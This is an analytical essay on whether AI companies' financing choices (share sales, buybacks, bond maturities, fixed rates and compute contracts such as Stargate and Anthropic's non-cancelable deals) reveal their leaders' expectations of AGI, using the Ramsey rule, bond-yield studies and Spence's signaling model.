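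The nonvoting shares are also meant to give Zuckerberg a way to pay a possible California wealth tax, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026), presumably because he could sell them without losing control of Meta. The company hasn't agreed terms for the stock offering and doesn't expect to start it before 2027.

A share sale is probably weak evidence that a company does not expect AGI soon. For example, 50 percent of cash-strapped companies that expect AGI soon might sell shares, compared with 60 percent of those that expect steady scaling. A sale would then lower the probability that a cash-strapped company expects AGI soon from, say, 20 percent to 17 percent.

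### Payout decisions that would be better evidence

A company that stopped its payouts while it had plenty of cash would be more informative, and Meta came closest to doing this. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Stock Buybacks Vanish as AI Spending Spree Eats Up Cash* (2026) reports that among the four biggest spenders, only Microsoft bought back shares in the first quarter of 2026. Meta still had large savings in the middle of the year, so it could have continued buybacks for a while. But it had already announced its 2026 budget in January, and its managers could see the cash shortage coming, so stopping buybacks adds little to what the budget had shown.

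If Microsoft stopped its buybacks while it still had cash to spare, that would be clearer evidence that its leaders expect AGI soon. Perhaps 30 percent of companies in that position would stop if their leaders expected AGI soon, compared with 10 percent if they expected steady scaling. On those estimates, stopping would raise a 20 percent probability that Microsoft's leaders expect AGI soon to 43 percent. But Microsoft's $4.4 billion of buybacks in the third quarter comes to less than $18 billion a year, under half the cost of a one-gigawatt site.

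Cutting a dividend would be a more drastic step. The five companies' dividends total about $49 billion a year, enough for one and a quarter such sites, and the total rose in 2026. Companies in trouble also cut dividends, so an outsider would have to check that the money went into compute. If Alphabet's managers thought its shares were worth one and a half times the market price, every dollar of dividends they funded by selling shares would cost existing owners $1.50. Alphabet kept paying its dividend while it sold shares, which suggests that its managers think the shares are less undervalued than that, or that a cut would badly frighten investors.

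Selling a profitable business that has little to do with AI would be even better evidence of short AGI expectations. Suppose a hyperscaler could sell a business that earns $5 billion a year for $100 billion, enough to pay for about two and a half one-gigawatt sites. Investors who underrate AGI would underprice the hyperscaler's shares, but they would have no reason to underprice that business, and might overprice it if AGI would disrupt it. Managers who expect AGI soon should therefore sell the business before they sell shares. The sale would be much weaker evidence if the business was already shrinking or lenders had refused to provide the money.

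## Debt maturity and fixed-rate borrowing

A company that borrows instead of selling shares has to choose how long to borrow for and whether to fix the interest rate. AGI could change borrowing costs, so these choices might show whether the company's leaders expect it.

### Why AGI might raise interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People save partly so that they will have money later. If they expect to be much richer in a few years, they have less reason to save now, and if they expect humanity to be extinct, they have none. With fewer people willing to lend, the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) has to rise. Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

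r = ρ + σ × g

Chow and colleagues model the real interest rate as r = ρ + σg, where g is the growth rate, ρ measures how strongly people prefer consuming now, including because they might die, and σ measures how much they dislike swings in consumption. They set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. Growth of 2 percent then gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31 percent. A risk of extinction also raises the rate by increasing ρ.

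Data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada show faster growth after periods of higher real rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) reports a similar link using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Evidence about extinction is much thinner, so the paper relies on how individuals behave. For example, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

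At the end of 2022, the US government paid a real rate of only 1.6 percent on 30-year bonds. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was wrong. If it was wrong, anyone who recognized this could profit by borrowing while rates were low.

The 31 percent figure assumes that everyone is certain about future growth. Uncertainty lowers it a lot. If AGI makes people rich, an extra $1,000 will hardly matter to them, so people today value a bond mainly for what it would buy in a future without AGI. The table applies the same formula to a case in which AGI might arrive in three years and raise growth from 2 percent to 30 percent from then on.

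| Probability investors give AGI in three years | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 22.6% | 28.2% |

Low 30-year rates are strong evidence that investors aren't certain AGI will come early, but weak evidence that they give early AGI less than a 20 percent chance.

### What a fixed rate is worth

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for 30 years at a fixed 6 percent. It pays $60 million a year and repays the $1 billion at the end. Three years later, similar companies have to pay 12 percent. The value of the company's remaining payments, in millions of dollars, is:

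60 × (1 − 1.12^−27)/0.12 + 1,000/1.12^27 ≈ 523

The company could buy back its debt for about half of what it borrowed, or keep paying 6 percent while its rivals pay 12. A five-year fixed-rate loan would bring a small gain, and a floating-rate loan would bring none because its interest would rise with the market.

| Rate for similar companies three years later | Value of a five-year loan at 6% | Value of a 30-year bond at 6% |
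|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,038 million | $1,327 million |
| 6% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 6.5% | $991 million | $937 million |
| 12% | $899 million | $523 million |

Someone who borrows long-term at a fixed rate gains only if interest rates rise more than lenders expected, because lenders who foresaw the rise would have charged more at the start.

Falling inflation can reduce or erase the gain from locking in a fixed rate, because companies usually promise fixed payments in dollars. Suppose a company borrows at a market rate of 6 percent, and AGI then raises real rates by six points. The market rate would rise to 12 percent if inflation stayed at 2 percent, but only to 8 percent if AGI made goods so much cheaper that inflation fell to −2 percent.

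The gain is also small for a hyperscaler. In February 2026, Alphabet sold $5.75 billion of dollar bonds due in 2056 or 2066. If rates doubled, those bonds would lose about half their value. That would save Alphabet roughly $3 billion, less than 0.1 percent of its stock market value. Even an executive who expected AGI by 2029 could therefore reasonably leave the choice of maturity to the finance department.

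### Objections to the argument

Interest rates might not rise much if AGI enriches only a few people, because everyone else would still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have more influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30 percent a year would have to benefit the whole economy.

A later model by the economist Caleb Maresca challenges that reply. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. If Maresca is right, a company that expects AGI should avoid locking in today's rates.

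*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households' wealth determines how much AI labor they control after AGI. Households therefore race to build up wealth beforehand, which can push interest rates back up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes an objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, people might save more if they thought AGI would produce treatments for aging that no amount of money can buy today.

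Uncertainty can also keep rates low, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI boom raises expected long-term growth to about 7 percent a year but raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. In the example, a half-point rise would lower the 30-year bond's value to $937 million, so the borrower would gain $63 million instead of $477 million.

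Another possibility is that bond traders don't think about AGI at all. In a March 2026 podcast, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why interest rates don't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Inattentive traders would make interest rates a weaker forecast of AGI, but they would help a company that wanted to bet on it, since the company could borrow before traders caught on. At least one large bond investor is paying attention to AI, though. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that AI may lower rates over the medium term even if it eventually speeds up growth.

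### How bond yields respond to AI news

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If investors had raised their growth forecasts after each release, the Ramsey rule would predict higher yields. Long-term yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

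To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds, they found changes as large as the real ones about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time in a 30-day window. The evidence that the fall lasts is therefore weaker.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' median predicted date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. Bond investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to the simple argument. In a standard model, the fall would mean that investors had become slightly less optimistic about growth, or slightly less worried about an extreme outcome such as extinction.

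Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a different explanation. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Higher tax revenue doesn't directly explain why corporate yields also fell, as the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper found. Andrews and Farboodi also cite Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields instead rose after releases of AI models that anyone can download.

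An executive who expected rapid progress and trusted the results for closed models would borrow for a few years and refinance later at a lower rate. Someone persuaded by Chow and colleagues would borrow for 30 years. Leaders with short AGI expectations could sensibly do either, so the likelihood ratio for long borrowing moves toward one. A change of 0.1 points around a model release may be a poor guide to what would happen if AGI arrived.

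Companies sell so many bonds to pay for AI that yields can rise even if no one expects AGI. Researchers at AMRO, an economic research body that covers Asia, found that hyperscalers' bond announcements raised 10-year US government yields by nearly 0.04 percentage points, Newsroom America (2026) reports. The yield on 30-year US government bonds was near a 20-year high in August 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean that investors had begun to expect AGI.

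### What Alphabet and Meta borrowed

By mid-August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and other hyperscalers had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026). The five largest hyperscalers' US bond sales averaged $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to a separate count by Bank of America.

In February, Alphabet raised almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026)) by selling bonds in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs. The dollar bonds mature between 2029 and 2066 and pay between 3.7 and 5.75 percent (Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026)). Their average maturity is about 15 years. The sterling sale included £1 billion at 6.125 percent that Alphabet doesn't have to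 repay until 2126.

Alphabet's later sales were less unusual. In August it sold $25 billion of bonds in ten maturities from two to 40 years (新浪财经's *谷歌母公司Alphabet发行250亿美元投资级债券* (2026)). It paid higher yields than before and said it would now borrow in the US market twice a year (Dina's *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (2026)). In November it sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, with maturities of two to 30 years (EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026)). The same month, it raised another C$6 billion in Canada (BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026)).

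Long maturities weren't new for Alphabet. Its *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists notes due in 2064 that were not part of February's dollar or sterling sales.

Meta's record is easier to compare over time because it has sold bonds every year since its first sale in 2022. The earlier terms come from Davis Polk's *Meta Platforms debut $10 billion senior notes offering* and *Meta Platforms $8.5 billion senior notes offering*, and from Meta's *Prospectus Supplement* and *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025). The November 2026 terms come from Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026) and Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). The average maturities are calculated from the size of each bond.

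| Meta's sale | Amount | Longest bond | Average maturity | Rate on the shortest bond (four to five years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 billion | 40 years | 19 years | 3.5% |
| 2023 | $8.5 billion | 40 years | 21 years | 4.6% |
| 2024 | $10.5 billion | 40 years | 23 years | 4.3% |
| October 2025 | $30 billion | 40 years | 19 years | 4.2% |
| November 2026, dollars | $15 billion | 30 years | Under 20 years | 5.85% |
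| November 2026, euros | €9 billion | 38 years | 15 years | 4.3% |

Meta's average borrowing term was longest in 2024, before Zuckerberg made superintelligence the center of his pitch to investors. Its maturities have since shortened somewhat. If he expected AGI to raise interest rates, and if that belief influenced the company's borrowing, its maturities should have lengthened.

Meta's shorter maturities are only slight evidence against it expecting AGI soon, because long borrowing had become more expensive. Its longest dollar bond in November paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, nearly 0.9 points more than the bonds it sold in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). An extra 0.9 points on $15 billion costs $135 million a year.

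Fixed rates are just as uninformative. Meta fixed the rate on every bond in its sales from 2022 to 2025 and in its 2026 euro sale, and Alphabet did the same with its dollar and sterling bonds in February. When a company always borrows at fixed rates, another fixed-rate bond reveals nothing new. A company can also pay a bank to swap its fixed payments for floating ones, so outsiders have to check for swaps before treating a fixed rate as a bet on interest rates.

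AI labs have less choice about how long they borrow for. OpenAI is still losing billions of dollars a quarter, and few lenders would give such a company a fixed rate for 30 years. If it borrowed only for short periods, that would be weak evidence of when its leaders expect AGI.

### Ordinary reasons to borrow for decades

Investors bid £9.5 billion for Alphabet's £1 billion 100-year bond, according to City AM's *Google's 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears*. Pension funds and insurers like very long bonds because they want predictable income to match payments they must make decades from now. A company doesn't need a view on AGI to sell a 100-year bond. Motorola sold one in 1997, and the French energy company EDF sold one in 2021 (Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026)).

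This demand made the extra years cheap. Alphabet pays 6.125 percent on the 100-year bond and 5.875 percent on the sterling bond due in 2058, so the extra 68 years cost it £2.5 million a year. An executive who wanted to profit from an AGI-driven rise in rates would still get nearly all the benefit from 30-year debt. If similar companies had to pay 12 percent three years later, the 100-year bond would be worth about £510 million, barely less than the 30-year bond in the example, because payments due after 2056 have almost no value at that rate.

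Suppose that 12 percent of large companies with a short expectation would sell a 100-year bond on these terms, compared with 10 percent of those expecting steady scaling. An outsider who gave Alphabet's leaders a 20 percent chance of holding a short expectation would raise that estimate to 23 percent after the sale.

Companies can also issue long-term debt to match long-lived assets. A company that pays for a 40-year building with a five-year loan has to refinance several times over the building's life. Alphabet's February bond sales in dollars and sterling included about $10 billion of debt due in 20 years or more, while it spent about $18 billion on data centers in the third quarter. Only the 100-year bond clearly outlasts what Alphabet is building, and it made up about 4 percent of the money raised that month.

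A company that fears a slump also has a reason to borrow long, because a loan that falls due during the slump might be expensive or impossible to replace. An executive who expected AI to disappoint might therefore have sold the same 30-year bonds as one who expected AGI by 2029. Lenders' demand was already weakening in late 2026. Alphabet's August sale drew about $115 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds, or 4.6 times the amount on offer. Its euro sale in November drew a little over €17 billion for €6 billion, or 2.8 times (Kitson (2026), in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*).

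### Borrowing that would be informative

A company would reveal more if it paid a lot extra to borrow for much longer than its assets will last. Meta's euro bonds show how to estimate the belief behind such a choice. The bonds due in 2031 pay 4.3 percent and those due in 2065 pay 6.4 percent, so on €1 billion the longer debt costs an extra €63 million over three years. If rates then rose by six points, the longer debt would lose about €476 million in value and the shorter debt about €68 million, so the borrower would gain €408 million more from the longer debt. As a bet on interest rates alone, the longer debt breaks even if the chance of such a rise is 63/408, or about 15 percent.

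Meta may have paid the extra interest to avoid refinancing, rather than because its leaders see a 15 percent chance of AGI within three years. Most of what it is building with long-term debt will also last for decades. The estimate would be more convincing if Meta had used 38-year debt to buy servers that last six years.

The right to repay early would help separate these explanations. Large companies' bonds usually allow early repayment, but at a price that rises when market rates fall, so the borrower can't save money by refinancing. A right to repay at face value would let the company in the example replace its 6 percent debt if rates fell to 4 percent, instead of carrying a burden worth $1,327 million. Someone who gave AGI a 30 percent chance might pay for that protection, because it would limit the loss if rates fell and keep most of the gain if AGI raised them. A borrower who was certain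 that rates would rise wouldn't need it.

Pension funds dislike bonds that a company can repay whenever rates fall, because early repayment ends the predictable income they wanted. A company that sold long bonds with this right would have to pay a higher interest rate, so cheap money from pension funds couldn't explain its choice. Suppose 12 percent of companies that expect AGI soon would finance servers with such bonds, compared with 5 percent of those that expect steady scaling. If an outsider thought there was a 20 percent chance that a company's leaders expected AGI soon, seeing the company sell these bonds would raise that estimate to 38 percent. An executive who feared a slump might make the same choice, so the outsider would also want to know whether the company was borrowing to expand faster than its customers' orders required or only to replace loans about to fall due.

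## When spending signals conviction to outsiders

Companies know that outsiders study their spending for clues, so they have a reason to spend, or promise to spend, partly for show. Executives who think AGI is decades away may still want investors and researchers to believe they expect it soon. Economists have a theory of when such displays should be convincing.

### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell able applicants from weak ones before hiring them. An able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a weak one 1. Applicants can get an education, and y units of it cost a weak worker y but an able worker only y/2.

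Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker who gets the education nets 2 − y*, which beats 1 only if y* is below 1. An able worker nets 2 − y*/2, which beats 1 if y* is below 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers study, so the employer can rely on the diploma as a sign of ability. If y* is below 1, everyone studies and the diploma no longer shows who is able.

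To work, a signal has to cost more for people who lack the hidden quality it is meant to show, and by enough that they won't copy it. If education cost people with and without that quality the same, both groups would make the same choice, however expensive it was.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. An executive who expects AGI in 2045 can say "2028" as easily as one who expects it in 2028. Such a statement can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a pilot reports a plane's altitude to air traffic control. But a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to exaggerate.

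### A $50 billion commitment

Suppose a company would gain $20 billion by convincing outsiders that it expects AGI soon, because investors would pay more for its shares and good researchers would join. It can sign a compute commitment that will lose $50 billion if AGI doesn't come soon. Leaders who expect AGI soon put the chance of that loss at 30 percent, so they expect to lose $15 billion, which is less than the gain, and they sign. Skeptical leaders put the chance at 80 percent, so they expect to lose $40 billion and don't sign. Outsiders can therefore tell from the commitment which kind of leaders the company has.

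Now suppose that lenders and partners would bear 70 percent of the loss.

| Who bears the $50 billion loss | Believers expect to lose | Skeptics expect to lose | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $15 billion | $40 billion | Believers |
| Lenders and partners bear 70 percent | $4.5 billion | $12 billion | Both |

Both expected losses are now below the $20 billion reward, so both kinds of leaders sign and the signal fails. If x is the amount the company itself would lose, in billions of dollars, the signal works only when:

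0.3x < 20 < 0.8x

So x must be between $25 billion and about $67 billion. If partners bear 70 percent of a $50 billion loss, the company has only $15 billion at risk. Even a potential loss of $80 billion shared this way would be less convincing than a $50 billion loss that the company bears alone.

The example also assumes that the investment pays off only if AGI comes soon. If ordinary customers would fill the data centers in half the cases where it doesn't, the skeptics' expected loss falls from $40 billion to $20 billion, which leaves them indifferent about signing, and at better odds they would sign. A company can therefore send a costly signal of confidence in demand without expecting AGI soon.

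Some commitments would make sense even if outsiders never saw them. If the deal in the example also earned more than about $21 billion when AGI arrived, believers would sign it for the profit alone. Spence noted that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signaling, and I suspect the same is true of most companies that sign compute contracts.

### From announcement to take-or-pay

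How much a company has at risk depends on what it would cost to back out. A company can drop an announced plan and lose almost nothing beyond some embarrassment. A letter of intent records terms that two companies hope to agree on, and usually leaves both free to walk away. Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

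With a cancellable contract, the buyer risks whatever it has already paid plus any exit fee. A take-or-pay contract binds the buyer much more tightly, because it pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Billing starts when the supplier delivers the chips (Sean 2026, *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment*), so a late data center also delays the buyer's payments.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed compute contracts at face value, counting capped deals at their maximum amounts.

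| Terms, November 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancelable | $441.7 billion | None listed |
| Partly cancellable | $218 billion | $42.4 billion |
| No disclosed cancellation terms | – | $688 billion |
| Total signed | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |

Anthropic's non-cancelable contracts include minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can still leave these contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. OpenAI's terms are mostly unknown because it has made no public filing of its own. AIStockWire had to rely on suppliers' filings and company announcements, which don't show whether OpenAI could cancel.

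To estimate how much a company is risking, an outsider can subtract from the announced spending the part the company could cancel and then the part that others would lose. If a company announces $100 billion, only 40 percent of it is binding, and partners would bear 70 percent of any loss, the company has at most $12 billion at risk. That is less than half of what the signal in the example requires.

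### Stargate, from pledge to contract

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced a joint venture to build data centers for OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners wrote that the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility. Because the partners were still finalizing definitive agreements, the pledge was weak evidence of conviction, although Oracle and its partners were already building in Texas.

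Contracts followed, but not in the form the partners had described. Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop another 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI, which took the project past 5 of its planned 10 gigawatts, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. OpenAI presented the deal as an expansion of Stargate, but the technology commentator M.G. Siegler thought that the joint venture itself still existed only in name. AIStockWire lists Oracle's contracts with OpenAI at about $300 billion, so by late 2026 signed agreements with one supplier equaled 60 percent of the original pledge. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the pledge was for investment in infrastructure and the contracts are for OpenAI's future payments to Oracle.

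Construction has also started. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites as of April 2026, with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, most of it due by the end of 2028. Only the Abilene site was running. Epoch AI first estimated its operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, then lowered the estimate to 0.3 a week later. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026), the site in Milam County, Texas, will cost an estimated $32.5 billion and had none of its planned computing capacity online by July. At Milam's cost per gigawatt, all seven sites would cost roughly $250 billion, half of the pledge.

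Plans at these sites can still change. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to 2.1 but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is about as much capacity as the seven sites combined.

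OpenAI's overall total has moved up and down more than Stargate's.

| Date | OpenAI's total | What the number was |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | More than $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure spending "in the coming years" |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for spending by 2030, given to investors |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Projection for 2026–2030 in a private presentation |
| November 2026 | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts, by AIStockWire's count |

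OpenAI had described the $1.4 trillion as a commitment, according to Fortune (2026). Within months it told investors to expect less than half of that, though possibly over a shorter period. If OpenAI could lower the figure without paying a penalty, much of the $1.4 trillion wasn't binding. The earlier total was based on partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 gigawatts, and much about those deals remained unclear, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*.

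OpenAI's signed contracts are now real enough to matter, but their total value overstates what its owners have at risk. In its July presentation, OpenAI put 2026 revenue at roughly $36 billion, about 5 percent of that total. Paying for the contracts therefore depends on much higher revenue in later years and on new investors. If both failed to appear, OpenAI would run out of money long before it had paid its suppliers, and they would bear the remaining loss. Its owners can lose their whole investment but no more. Once a company's commitments far exceed what it could pay in a bad year, adding another $100 billion barely changes what its owners stand to lose, so it gives little further evidence of what they believe.

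### Who loses if OpenAI can't pay

OpenAI doesn't own the hardware at any of the seven Stargate sites. Epoch AI expects Oracle to own it at five and SoftBank at the other two. Oracle therefore has to raise money years before OpenAI has paid for the capacity. In November 2026 Oracle raised $20 billion to complete the funding for its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It said it didn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year.

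Some of OpenAI's other partners are very small relative to what they have promised to deliver. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated that SB Energy's largest commitment from an AI lab was 2,057 times its annual revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle. A company that size can deliver only if lenders fund it, so the lenders would bear part of the risk.

Stock prices give a rough idea of which companies investors think are exposed. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Many people had believed it was about $70 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day, Oracle's 6 percent, and AMD's and Broadcom's 5 percent each. Other news may have contributed.

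A partner that risks its own money has a reason to check OpenAI's forecasts, so Oracle's contract is some evidence that Oracle expects OpenAI to pay. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders think about AGI. Nvidia's $30 billion investment is less convincing than it looks because OpenAI spends heavily on Nvidia's chips, and part of the money is likely to return to Nvidia as sales. An investor with nothing to sell to OpenAI would be taking a bigger risk with the same amount.

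### What each audience rewards

Governments reward jobs and domestic investment. Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison announced Stargate at the White House beside President Trump on the second day of his administration. Trump said it would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately" (Just Security). S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that the partners were taking advantage of the political publicity. Trump also offered to help with emergency declarations, according to Fortune (2025). Whatever a company thought about AGI, it could get these benefits on the day of the announcement, years before anyone could check whether it had spent the money.

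I'd guess that 60 percent of labs in OpenAI's position would have made such a pledge if their leaders expected AGI soon, compared with 50 percent if their leaders expected steady scaling. An outsider who saw a 20 percent chance that OpenAI's leaders expected AGI soon would raise that estimate to only 23 percent after the pledge.

Investors don't always welcome bigger spending plans. Futurism describes them growing uneasy about enormous ones before OpenAI gave its lower target of $600 billion in February. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares it with the public target. The two figures may differ partly because the February one covered compute and the July one included infrastructure, but they were also meant for different audiences. The July presentation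 forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and cut the cash OpenAI expected to burn by then from $305 billion to $278 billion. Suppliers want large orders from customers who will be able to pay, so the higher spending figure and these forecasts would both appeal to them.

Researchers choosing an employer care how many chips they will have for their experiments, mostly in the next year or two. A pledge for 2029 does little for them, and 0.3 gigawatts at Abilene 15 months after the announcement helps only slightly more. Recruits can also ask people at the lab how long they wait for chips. They should therefore be harder to impress with a headline than the general public.

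A large commitment may persuade a rival to build less if the rival thinks the market will already have enough capacity or suppliers have nothing left to sell. It can also push the rival to build more. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more gain than spending $300 billion, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. A binding contract should discourage a rival more than an announcement does, because the buyer can't quietly drop it. Companies also try to keep rivals out of ordinary markets, so neither a contract nor an announcement made for this purpose requires a belief in AGI.

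### When a company buys less

Buying less compute than rivals can also signal doubt that AGI will soon bring in large revenue. Suppose a lab that did so would look prudent and gain $10 billion through cheaper loans and calmer investors, but would miss $40 billion of profit if AGI arrived soon and brought in revenue quickly. Leaders who give that outcome a 70 percent chance expect to lose $28 billion by holding back, so they don't hold back. Leaders who give it a 20 percent chance expect to lose $8 billion, which is less than the gain, so they buy less compute.

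That is roughly how Patel read Anthropic's purchasing in February 2026. He also pointed out that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028. By then, he thought, its geniuses in a data center might already have arrived, and he would have expected it to reinvest everything. Amodei replied that the 2028 date was only the company's best attempt at a forecast for investors.

The calculation changes for leaders who expect AGI soon but doubt that revenue will follow quickly, which was Amodei's reason for caution. If they think there is a 70 percent chance of early AGI but only a one in three chance that its revenue would arrive in time, they expect to lose about $9 billion by holding back. They will then hold back, as the skeptics do, so outsiders can't tell the two groups apart.

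The head of a lab with smaller spending plans can easily call them disciplined, and has an obvious reason to, whether or not doubt about AGI explains them. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" but that being responsible meant thinking carefully about risk, not buying less. The Decoder took his remarks about careless competitors as a likely jab at OpenAI, which had announced at least three times the roughly ten gigawatts of capacity that Anthropic was reportedly planning.

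Anthropic's later purchases make doubt about AGI a slightly less likely explanation. In September 2026 it had $517 billion of compute deals to OpenAI's $750 billion, according to figures from The Information that Parekh cites. By November, on AIStockWire's separate count, the gap had shrunk to about $59 billion. But leaders who doubted AGI would also have bought more after revenue grew so quickly. The contract terms are more informative than the total, because a lab that only wanted to look committed could have sought the same total with easier exits. Anthropic gave up most of its right to leave $441.7 billion of contracts, which suggests confidence in demand, unless its suppliers refused to reserve the capacity on any other terms.
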